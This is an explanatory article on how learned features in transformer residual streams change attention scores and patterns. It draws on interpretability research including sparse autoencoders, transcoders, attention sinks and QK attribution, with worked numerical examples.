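# How learned features alter information routing in transformer attention

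## How does a transformer move information between tokens, and what is a feature?

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token computes a probability for every possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, originally for translation. Its central component is attention, through which the computation at one token draws on information from earlier tokens. The model selects those tokens separately for each text, using the vectors it holds at each position. Researchers reverse-engineering trained networks have found that these vectors break down, at least in part, into meaningful directions, called features. A feature can therefore affect a later layer indirectly, by changing which tokens attention draws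 on.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Nothing about the word "Aunt" favours Sally over Mary or May, so the name had to come from further back in the text.

### The residual stream

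The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 512 of them in the original transformer, tens of thousands in some large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain feed-forward network. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something and adds the result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer roughly like this, with $x_t$ for the vector at token $t$:

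$$x_t^{mid} = x_t + \sum_{heads\ h} attn_h(x_t;\ x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

$$x_t^{next} = x_t^{mid} + MLP(x_t^{mid})$$

(This leaves out normalization, which rescales the vector before each part uses it.) The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component subtracts it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

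The MLP takes only $x_t^{mid}$, the vector at its own token, and the same MLP runs separately at every position. At the final "Aunt", it can use the fact that the word is "Aunt" to register, for instance, that a name is likely to follow. It cannot produce "Sally" in particular unless information about Sally has already reached that position. Attention is the only part of the transformer that takes in vectors from other positions, so all information that moves between tokens moves through attention heads.

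### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads, eight in the original transformer. They run in parallel, each with its own weights, and each adds its output to the residual stream. For a single head, let position $i$ be the final "Aunt".

1. The head multiplies the residual stream at "Aunt" by a matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. This is a much shorter vector, 64 numbers in the original model. Loosely, it encodes what this position is looking for.
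2. It multiplies the residual stream at every position $j$ by another matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Loosely, the key encodes what a position has to match against.
3. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. In a language model, positions after $i$ get a score of minus infinity, so no token can draw on text that comes after it.
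4. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
5. A third matrix gives each position a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and the head averages the values using the weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
6. A last matrix maps the average back to full size, and the head adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at "Aunt".

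The division in step 3 keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key vector. If those entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which makes training difficult.

Softmax also makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions. Suppose only four positions matter, and the head scores "Sally" at 4, "loved" and "visiting" at 1 each, and "I" at 0. "Sally" then gets a weight of about 0.89. If the score for "visiting" rises to 4 and the others stay the same, the weight on "Sally" falls to 0.48. Adding the same amount to all four scores changes none of the weights. A score therefore affects where the head attends only relative to the other scores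 in its row.

### Where to look and what to carry

Elhage and colleagues pointed out in the 2021 framework paper that these steps collapse into two. Queries and keys only ever appear in a dot product with each other, so their matrices merge into one, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, and the score becomes $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, up to the scaling. Values and outputs merge in the same way into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The whole head is then

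$$head(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head carries from the positions it attends to. Merging each pair of weights into a single matrix helps us understand the model, but the merged matrices are far too large to run efficiently. For the Aunt Sally prompt, a QK circuit has to make the last "Aunt" attend to "Sally", and an OV circuit has to turn the residual stream at "Sally" into an output that makes "Sally" likely as the next token.

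Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, an attention head can make wrong continuations more likely. The framework paper found this often in very small models, with one layer and no MLPs, and called such cases bugs. For example, a head can learn that "keep" earlier in a text makes "mind" likely after "in" and "bay" likely after "at". The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends back to "keep". The OV circuit determines what "keep" contributes once the head attends to it, which is a boost to both "mind" and "bay", regardless of the preposition. The same head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

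The framework paper justifies studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. Suppose we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. In an attention-only model, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the fixed patterns contain everything the QK circuits did. In a model with MLPs, more nonlinearity remains, but fixing the patterns still removes the part due to attention.

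In a model with many layers, though, both circuits of a head read from the same residual stream, which earlier layers have already added to. Suppose an early layer adds a vector at the "Sally" token. This vector can change what a later head moves from "Sally" by altering the value, or how strongly other positions attend to "Sally" by altering the key. It can change attention this way even when it has no effect through the OV circuit.

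### Features as directions

The individual numbers in the residual stream are a poor guide to what such an addition might consist of, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different numbers. Directions are preserved, in the sense that they rotate along with everything else.

A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents something and is active to different degrees on different inputs. In the classic example from word embeddings, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a vector with several active features as a weighted sum, $x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$, where each $W$ is a feature's direction and each $x$ is how active it is. Directions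 suit the architecture because heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and a single multiplication can measure how much of a direction is present.

The phrase "stands for something" is the vague part of the definition. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, since cat and car are plausible features but cat-plus-car looks like a mixture of two. Requiring that people understand a feature could exclude things a network has learned but people have not. The 2022 paper tentatively defines features as properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

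Real networks do not have that many neurons, and this leads to superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that fit at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap, they cause interference: when one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it seems slightly active too. Interference is a small problem if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored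 four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, it would explain why single neurons in language models are so often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

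### Finding features, and what is left over

Sparsity also offers a way to get the features back out. Bricken and colleagues and, independently, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that takes one of the model's internal vectors $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

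$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. The SAE is trained to keep the error $e$ small, with a penalty for using many features at once. Training does not specify what each feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active.

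Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Many SAEs now exist for larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained on the Qwen3 models. Those for the smallest model have dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

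The error $e$ never goes away. He and colleagues measured its effect by replacing the model's original vectors with the rebuilt ones and checking how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions generally worsened more for the outputs of attention layers than for MLP outputs or the residual stream. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, that an experimenter who edits a feature also has to keep $e$ in place. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of deleting whatever the SAE missed. In attention, $e$ also goes into the queries and keys, so part of every score comes from something without a label.

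A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of reconstructing the vector it receives, it takes the *input* of an MLP and predicts the MLP's *output*, again as a sparse sum of directions. It can therefore replace the MLP, which makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. An SAE feature before an MLP and one after it are separated by thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the link between the two features changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues show that for two transcoder features in different layers at the same token, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads. They could also tell what some features do from the weights alone. One such feature in GPT-2 small responds most to the tokens "oglu",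 "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of mainly Polish surnames.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at each token. Their transcoders are cross-layer: a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the largest such transcoder gave the same top next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts.

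Some learned features reflect the tool as well as the model. A dictionary may split one concept across several features, or a specialized feature may absorb part of a broader one, which then stays inactive where one would expect it to fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn that an inactive feature does not prove that information is missing. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives both effects from the training objective. He proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is. For example, every aunt is a relative, but such a dictionary could not contain an "aunt" feature that fires only when a "relative" feature does, even if the model stored the two concepts that way. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of the features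 active in late layers were near-copies of single MLP neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs.

It seems safest to treat a label like "Polish surnames" as a hypothesis about what a direction represents. Changing the direction and observing how the model responds tests that hypothesis more strongly than reading examples does. This test can still mislead, because the change may affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

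Ameisen and colleagues use transcoder features to build attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature on one prompt contributes to later features and to the output. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the "Sally" token to the output "Sally". Kamath and colleagues state bluntly that this is not a useful explanation, since it amounts to saying that the model produced "Sally" because the last position attended to "Sally". The method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph cannot show why the last "Aunt" attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting", "sad", or the first "Aunt". The attention scores behind that choice are computed from the residual streams at the two positions, which are sums of features, but the graph does not show which of those features made "Sally" the match.

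## How can one direction change where a head looks, and what follows downstream?

With its scaling written out, the attention score between the last "Aunt" and "Sally" is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. Adding a direction to one vector therefore adds a separate term to the score and leaves the original term unchanged. The arithmetic is the same whether an earlier layer added the direction because a feature became active or an experimenter added it as a steering vector, a direction chosen to change the model's behaviour. It is exact for a head without normalization or rotary position encoding, but nearly all current models have both, which complicates the result.

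### Adding a direction to the query or the keys

Suppose the residual stream at position $i$, the one that is looking, gains a direction $u$ with strength $\alpha$. The score for each earlier position $j$ then changes by

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{\alpha\, u^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The change depends on $x_j$, so some tokens gain more than others, and some may lose. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) derives the same kind of term for a vector added directly to a head's queries.

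Suppose instead that a single earlier token $m$ gains a direction $w$ with strength $\beta$. Only the score for $m$ changes, by $\beta\, x_i^T W_{QK}\, w / \sqrt{d_k}$. This change depends on the query, so the same edit to "Sally" could draw more attention from "Aunt" but not from "feeling".

If every token gains $w$, then every score in the row changes by that same amount, because the expression no longer contains $j$. Call the shift $c$. It leaves the attention weights as they were, because the factor $e^c$ cancels:

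$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}$$

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) uses this invariance to show that the constant vector some models add to all keys is redundant, unlike the constants added to queries and values.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, work out all three cases for a vector added at every position. Added to the keys, it does nothing. Added to the values, it goes straight into the head's output at full strength, because the weights sum to one. Added to the queries as $\alpha q$, it changes the ratio between any two attention weights:

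$$\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\tilde A_{im}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, q^T (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Only the difference between the two keys matters here, so a query direction that overlaps equally with every key has no effect on attention, however large it is. Luo and colleagues state that attention stays the same exactly when the added query direction is at right angles to each key's deviation from the average key.

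Some steering methods add one direction $u$ to the residual stream at every position. This changes both queries and keys, so the score between query position $i$ and key position $j$ gains three terms, proportional to $u^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, $x_i^T W_{QK}\, u$ and $u^T W_{QK}\, u$. The last two are the same for all $j$, so they cancel in the softmax, and only the first changes that head's attention weights. If the experimenter adds $u$ only to the model's answer, the prompt's keys don't contain $u$, and the last two terms no longer cancel. Adding $u$ also changes the values and the MLP inputs, as Luo and colleagues point out, so a change in the model's behaviour does not by itself show that the attention weights were responsible.

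### From a changed score to a later feature

A downstream feature is one in a later layer that depends on what this head writes. If the head attended only to token $j$, the feature would receive an amount $c_j$, which the OV circuit determines. The feature's actual input from the head is the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j$.

Take three tokens with scores (2, 0, 0). Softmax gives them weights of about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). Suppose token 2 contributes 3 to the downstream feature before weighting, and the other tokens contribute nothing. After weighting, the feature's input is 0.32, which is below its activation threshold of 1, so it is inactive.

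If we now add a query-side direction that matches something on token 2 and raises that token's score by 3, the scores become (2, 3, 0), the weights become (0.26, 0.71, 0.04), and the downstream feature's input rises to 2.12. The feature switches on, even though token 2 carries the same information as before. The added direction doesn't need to contain anything the downstream feature reads. If we had frozen the attention pattern at its original values, the input would have stayed at 0.32 and the direction would have seemed irrelevant.

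The downstream response is far from proportional to the change in score. Adding 3 to a token's score multiplies the ratio of its attention to the combined attention on all other tokens by $e^3$, or about 20. In this example, the feature activates only when token 2 receives more than a third of the attention, which requires raising its score by a little over 1.4. No increase can push the feature's input above 3.

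For small changes in the scores, the change in the feature's input is approximately

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, \delta_{ij}\, (c_j - \bar c), \qquad \bar c = \sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j$$

The gradient estimate is positive when the tokens whose scores rise most carry more of what the feature reads than the current average. Here it predicts a rise of 0.86, but the true rise is 1.80. A method that relies on gradients can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a direction that shifts attention a lot.

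Suppression can be shown with a second prompt, where the scores are already (2, 3, 0) and the feature is on. A direction can turn the feature off by lowering token 2's score by 3 or by raising token 1's score by 3. Raising token 1's score changes the scores to (5, 3, 0), which reduces token 2's weight to 0.12 and the feature's input to 0.36, even though token 2's own score is still 3.

The same direction could turn the downstream feature on in one prompt and off in the other. This happens if the key-side feature it matches is on token 2 in the first prompt and on token 1 in the second. Whether the direction promotes or suppresses the downstream feature therefore depends on which token has a matching key-side feature and what that token carries. If no token has a matching feature, attention doesn't move. If the matching token carries nothing relevant, attention moves to it, but the downstream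 feature doesn't benefit and may lose input.

Kamath and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In one group of heads, "banana" features on the key side raised the attention score when "yellow" features were active on the query side, and lowered it when "red" features were. In another group, these effects were reversed. The two groups carry information from "banana" to different later features, one for plausible properties and one for discordant statements. We therefore can't predict which of these later features a "banana" feature will help activate just from knowing that it is active.

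### Competition between tokens

The suppression example also shows why a full explanation of one score can fail to explain the attention, since token 2 lost most of its weight even though its score didn't change. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, which divides a score among pairs of features. The method gives the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that determined how attention was divided among the positions.

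A partial remedy is to use relative attention, which Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) define in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* as a token's score minus the mean score of the other tokens. In the three-token example, adding the direction raises token 2's relative attention from −1 to 2. A token that gets more than an equal share of attention always has positive relative attention, but a token with positive relative attention can get less than an equal share. With scores of (2, 1.2, 0), the second token's relative attention is 0.2, but it gets only 28% of the weight because softmax gives most of the weight to the largest score.

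A token's share of attention also depends on how many other tokens there are. A token with a score of 3 gets 91% of the attention against two tokens with scores of 0, but only 17% against a hundred and 0.2% against ten thousand. So a direction that redirects a head in a short prompt may do almost nothing in a long one. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens accounted for 80% of the attention, so heads are fairly selective at that length. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that attention must eventually spread out as the context grows, because the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores is bounded.

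### When nothing matches

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it has to attend to something even if no token is a good match. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes this as a forced choice. Most trained models put the spare attention on a token that contributes little, usually the first one. Such a token is called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the special token that marks the start of the text.

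They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream by default.

The three-token example can describe a head of this kind. Token 1 can serve as the sink, since it has a score of 2 and carries nothing the downstream feature reads. The direction that raised token 2's score then shifted the head's attention from the sink to token 2. The sink's score is effectively a threshold that a match must exceed. If it had been 5 instead of 2, the same match would have failed, and the downstream feature's input would have been 0.36.

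*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax head to form an attention sink, putting nearly all its attention on the start token. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model put noticeable attention on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero regardless of content. But the model needs that content to compute the average at the trigger, so at the zero-output positions nearly all the attention must go to the start token. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer at some position. A version of attention without normalized weights solves the task with no sink, which is fairly convincing evidence that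 the sum-to-one rule forces the sink.

Models give the first token its high score in different ways. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant, the query bias, to all its queries. In the terms used above, this is a query-side direction that is always on. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed that only the keys at the first position align with it. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Removing the query bias reduced this to 25%. Giving the first token the second token's position vector reduced it to under 2%, while erasing the first token's identity made almost no difference. Many models without a query bias also have sinks, so this circuit is only one way of producing them.

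It is also unclear whether the sink is always empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that the sink is a null position with the view that it is a staging area, where the model stores information for later. If the second view is right, a direction that draws attention away from the sink may also keep the head from reading useful information stored there.

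Some recent models have a built-in sink. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each head has a learned score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token, and the model discards whatever weight it receives. As *Heads of Security* (2026) notes, this breaks the rule about common shifts, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the sink's score unchanged. Give the three-token example a built-in sink with a score of 2, and the tokens together get 56% of the attention. Raise all three token scores by 3, and they get 96%. The ratios between the tokens stay the same, but the head's output is much larger, so adding one direction to all the keys does have an effect in such a model. A built-in sink doesn't always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that one absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, while the first token remained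 the main sink in others. The final design leaves it out.

### When one head sets up another

So far the added direction has acted on the head that reads it. In a model with several layers, an earlier head may have written the direction that a later head's query or key uses, which interpretability researchers call Q-composition and K-composition. (In V-composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head carries.) For K-composition, let head 1 write to position $j$ and let head 2 use the result in its key. The score of head 2 then contains the term

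$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m A^{(1)}_{jm}\; x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_m$$

Head 2's score now includes head 1's attention weights. For Q-composition, the weights are $A^{(1)}_{im}$ instead, because head 1 writes to the query position.

The model's attention on the Aunt Sally prompt relies on K-composition. Kamath and colleagues found heads that copy information about the first "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token next to it. Later heads can use this information to identify "Sally" as an aunt's name. Without the earlier heads, the key at "Sally" would contain no information about the word before it.

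A direction can therefore affect a head that never reads it. Suppose that in the three-token example, token 2's score of 3 comes entirely from a feature that an earlier head copied there while giving 0.9 of its attention to the right source. A direction then diverts the earlier head, reducing its attention to that source to 0.3. In the later head, token 2's score drops from 3 to 1 and its weight from 0.71 to 0.24. The downstream feature's input falls from 2.12 to 0.73, which switches that feature off. If we examined only the later head, we would see that a key-side feature had weakened, but we would have to go back a layer to learn why.

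### Normalization

Current models generally rescale the residual stream before each attention layer. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which one can absorb into the weight matrices. If $r_i$ is the size of the residual stream at position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j}{r_i\, r_j \sqrt{d_k}}$$

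Adding a direction to a vector changes its size as well as its contents. On the query side, the new score is $\rho\,(s_{ij} + \delta_{ij})$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is computed with the old size and $\rho$ is the old size divided by the new one. This factor is the same for every key, but it can still change the softmax output, which stays the same when a constant is added to every score but not when every score is multiplied by one. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, makes the same point about the length of a query, which multiplies all the scores equally and so can sharpen or flatten the attention pattern but can't select a different key.

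Normalization also limits the effect of a strong direction. As $\alpha$ grows, $\rho$ shrinks, and the scores level off at the values $u$ alone would produce, with almost no influence from the query's original contents.

On the key side, a direction added to every residual stream no longer cancels exactly, because each token has its own $r_j$. It still cancels if it is added after normalization, as Torop and colleagues do. Kamath and colleagues use a linear approximation of the normalization step on the prompt they are studying, so that they can still divide the scores among features. This approximation works for explaining a score the model computed, but it becomes less accurate for predicting the effect of a large change.

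### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so position is one more direction in the residual stream and the formulas above cover it. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, as in this formula from *AdaRoPE* (2026):

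$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The head uses a different matrix for each distance, $W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K$, instead of a single $W_{QK}$. A query-side feature and a key-side feature can therefore match at one distance but not at another.

Each pair of numbers rotates at its own frequency $\theta$. At distance $r = i - j$, it contributes $a\cos(\theta r) + b\sin(\theta r)$ to the score, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the contents of the query and key (*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, 2026). When the query and key point the same way in a pair, $b = 0$ and the contribution is $a\cos(\theta r)$. With the usual settings, the fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so at a distance of three tokens its contribution is almost the negative of its full value. The slowest pair rotates by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so its contribution is still above 99% of its full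 value after a thousand tokens. A head can therefore use the slow pairs to match content over long distances and the fast pairs to pick out particular nearby positions.

RoPE is another exception to the rule that adding the same vector to every key has no effect. If the vector is added before the rotation, RoPE rotates it by a different angle at each position, so the change in score varies with distance. For example, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head generally attends to tokens unequally even when they all have the same input vector. The head does not necessarily favour recent tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that when two identical keys are at different distances from the query, the contents of the query and key help determine which one scores higher.

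Torop and colleagues leave RoPE out of their proof and say their arguments extend to it with minor modifications. This seems right for queries, if rotated keys replace the original ones. For keys, the result holds only if the vector is added after the rotation.

Kamath and colleagues leave position out of their analysis of the Aunt Sally example. They expect position to matter when a text mentions several names with titles, because each name should then attend to the nearest title before it, and the features in the residual stream may not be enough to identify that title.

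## How is an attention score divided among pairs of features?

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns, so the graphs do not show why the model attends where it does. To build a graph, they ran the model on one prompt, recorded every attention pattern and normalization denominator, and treated these as constants. They replaced the MLPs with transcoder features and added a term at each layer and token to correct the transcoders' errors. On that prompt, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

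With attention and normalization held constant, the input to each feature is a plain sum. The edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between the two features that run through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so it makes sense to say that the "Sally" features supplied, for instance, 60% of it. If attention could vary, there would be no unique way to divide the input like this. A feature on "Sally" would count once through the value and again through the key, where it affects how much the head takes from every token in the text, including tokens on which the feature is inactive.

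Ameisen and colleagues graphed how a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to the output, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mattered mainly by affecting attention patterns, which the graph omits. They found many prompts where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". As a remedy, they suggested dividing attention scores among pairs of features, but warned that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

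### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues put this into practice four months later, under the name QK attribution. Their version needs an SAE for the residual stream at each layer. For the querying position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the SAE gives

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_{a'} f_{a'}(x_j)\, d_{a'} + b + e_j$$

Substituting both into the score and multiplying out gives

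$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_{a'} f_a(x_i)\, f_{a'}(x_j)\, w_{aa'} + \text{(terms with a constant or an error)}, \qquad w_{aa'} = \frac{d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_{a'}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The weight $w_{aa'}$ measures how strongly the head matches feature $a$ on the query side with feature $a'$ on the key side, and it doesn't depend on the text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same formula and treats the full table of weights as a description of what the head could match, with the activations on a given text scaling each weight up or down.

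The query and the key each have features, a constant and an error, so there are nine groups of terms, five of which involve an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

They tried this on a version of the Aunt Sally prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue. The text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Here the final "Mary" is the query position and "Sue" is the key position. With made-up numbers, the main terms might look like this:

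| Query-side feature (activation) | Key-side feature (activation) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | "token after Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 3 |
| "name of an aunt" (1) | "name of an aunt" (1) | 1 | 1 |
| "Mary" (2) | "name of an aunt" (1) | 0 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt" (1) | "token after Mary" (3) | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **4** |

The score falls from 4 to 1 if we remove the "Mary" feature, the "token after Mary" feature, or both. The contribution of 3 therefore belongs to the pair, and we would count it twice if we credited each feature with the drop its removal causes.

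The table shows zeros for the cross terms because Kamath and colleagues found no strong contribution from them. This means the head performs at least two separate comparisons and adds the results. If it used one general signal for "this is the right name", "Mary" on the query side would also match "name of an aunt" on the key side. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification, because they saw several other kinds of terms. One of these paired the query-side constant with generic name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

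### From the score to the attention pattern

The table shows why "Sue" has a score of 4, but the attention it receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose only one other token receives a meaningful share of the attention, and its score is 2. "Sue" then gets 88%. If removing "Mary" lowers only the score for "Sue", from 4 to 1, its share drops to 27%. But "Mary" is a query-side feature, so it can contribute to every token's score. If it had also contributed 3 to the other token's score, removing it would lower both scores by 3, and "Sue" would keep its 88%.

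A large term in the sorted list may have no effect on where the head attends. A term that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side constant adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't change the softmax output, apart from the complications that normalization and RoPE introduce. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how much a contribution varies from token to token, so a large contribution that is equal for every token counts as zero.

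*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes credit through the softmax to the query and the key. It uses the same small-change formula that underestimated the rise in the earlier three-token example. Raising the score of a token that supplies less than the current average counts as negative, so the formula already accounts for some of the competition between tokens, but it can still be inaccurate when attention shifts by a large amount.

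With QK attribution, a researcher who wants to know why the head didn't attend to "visiting" has to look through the terms for "visiting" by hand, and there may be hundreds of tokens to check.

### Keeping the number of pairs manageable

If a hundred features are active at each position, one score on a single prompt contains 10,000 feature pairs, which a computer can sort easily. Describing a head on all texts is much harder. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small, which allow about 600 million query-key pairs. To shortlist pairs for one output feature, it keeps 100 key-side features and, for each of them, the 100 query-side features with the highest weights. It then selects a small number of these 10,000 pairs.

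Researchers were working on this expansion at least a year before Kamath and colleagues. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote the score as a double sum over pairs of SAE features. They combined this with graphs built using transcoders and fixed attention. They traced an output back through the fixed patterns, selected the attention scores that mattered, divided those among feature pairs, and then traced the features in those pairs back in the same way. In GPT-2 small, they found that an early head attends to square brackets regardless of the current token, mainly because of a bias in the head acting on bracket features. This is similar to the general preference for names in the Mary Sue example.

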